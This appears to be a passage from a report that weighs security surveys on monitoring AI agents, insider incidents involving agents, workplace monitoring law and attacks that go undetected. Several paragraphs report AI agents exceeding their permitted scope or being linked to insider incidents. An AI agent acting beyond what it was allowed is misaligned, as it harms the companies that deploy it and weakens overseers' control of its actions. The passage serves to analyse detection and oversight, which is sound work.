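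Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet 76% had baselines for people's logins, but only about half had them for agents or for service accounts. Simple scripts are easier to baseline than people, which might explain some of the confidence, but not in organisations that have no such baseline. Self-rated preparedness therefore looks like a weak guide to what a company has in place.

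One software company's security chief described trying to audit AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A healthcare security leader described a similar problem with authorised human users, who might log in several times in three months and then not return for up to a year. Software that treats long absences as suspicious would flag these users even though they were doing their jobs.

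When the survey asked where organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents, more than three times the share for the next most common answer. This result favours the survey's sponsor. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already had, and least often with products made to protect AI.

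### How many companies have had an incident

Trellix, another security vendor, surveyed 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that at 95% of the companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system had some link, however minor, to an insider incident in the past 12 months. Among companies that had an insider incident, AI systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average, compared with 43% for careless people and 29% for malicious ones.

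Other surveys found much lower shares. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the vendor Zenity commissioned, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The figure was 65% in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which the Alliance published five days later. According to The Paypers, Token Security, also a vendor, commissioned this second survey, which had 418 respondents.

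Some of the difference may be real, because large companies run more agents and Trellix asked several months later. But the definitions also differ. In the Trellix survey, 78% of respondents said their definition of insider risk included AI agents and machine identities. At least 17% must therefore have linked an agent to an insider incident even though their own definition excluded agents. They may have been thinking of an employee who caused harm while using an agent. The surveys show that incidents involving agents are common, but the definitions are too loose to give much indication of their frequency.

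The answers also depend on whom a survey asks. SANS asked 69 security executives some of the same questions as its main sample. Among the executives, 59% said management paid close attention to the SOC's needs in hiring and keeping staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. Trellix surveyed only security chiefs, who may know less than their analysts about how alerts are handled outside working hours.

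### Employee privacy and the rules on monitoring

Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents in the Trellix survey, named by 46% of security chiefs. In the same survey, 63% lacked sufficient visibility into how employees used AI tools. Gaining that visibility could mean recording what employees type into chatbots, which reveals far more about them than login times do.

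In October 2023, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. An employer needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, must normally tell staff what it collects and why, and should use the least intrusive method that achieves that purpose. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to workers, the employer must assess that risk in writing before monitoring starts. A company that collects login records to detect theft cannot simply reuse them to find out who starts work late.

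These rules do not forbid user behaviour analytics, but building a separate baseline of every employee's entire working day would be hard to defend as the least intrusive option. Monitoring only access to the stores that hold training data would be easier to justify, and it might also work better, since a narrower task can raise precision. Agents complicate the legal position because many work under an employee's login, so a log of the agent's activity may also record what that employee asked it to do.

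In a survey the regulator commissioned, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, and only 19% would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them. The questions concerned monitoring in general, so people might object less to software that checks only for stolen accounts. Almost one in five believed that an employer had monitored them. Abnormal AI's survey covered a different population in a later year, but if anything like 81% of organisations rely on behavioural detection, many employees probably do not realise that it covers them.

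### The attacks that nobody noticed

Surveys of security teams cannot measure how many attacks went undetected, because teams can report only the attacks they know about. If two companies each caught eight attacks last year, but one suffered ten and the other eighty, both would report eight incidents, and both security teams could honestly say that their detectors worked well.

Some analysts seem to recognise this. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether monitoring tools frequently failed to detect attacks, nine of the 20 respondents were neutral, five agreed and six disagreed. Only four were neutral about false positives, which analysts see every day.

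Missed attacks distort other survey answers too. Trellix's respondents said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, but those figures can't include incidents they had not yet discovered. A company that detected nine incidents in seven hours each would report an average of seven hours. If it then discovered a tenth that had gone undetected for 300 days, its average would rise to about 30 days.

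A survey could measure detection more accurately by asking about attacks that companies staged against themselves. Many companies hire red teams, which know exactly what they did and when. Respondents could report how many of those attacks the analysts caught, how long each took to reach a person, and how many alerts an AI system wrongly closed. The results would provide a figure for recall, the share of attacks detected, but only for the kinds of attack the red team tried.
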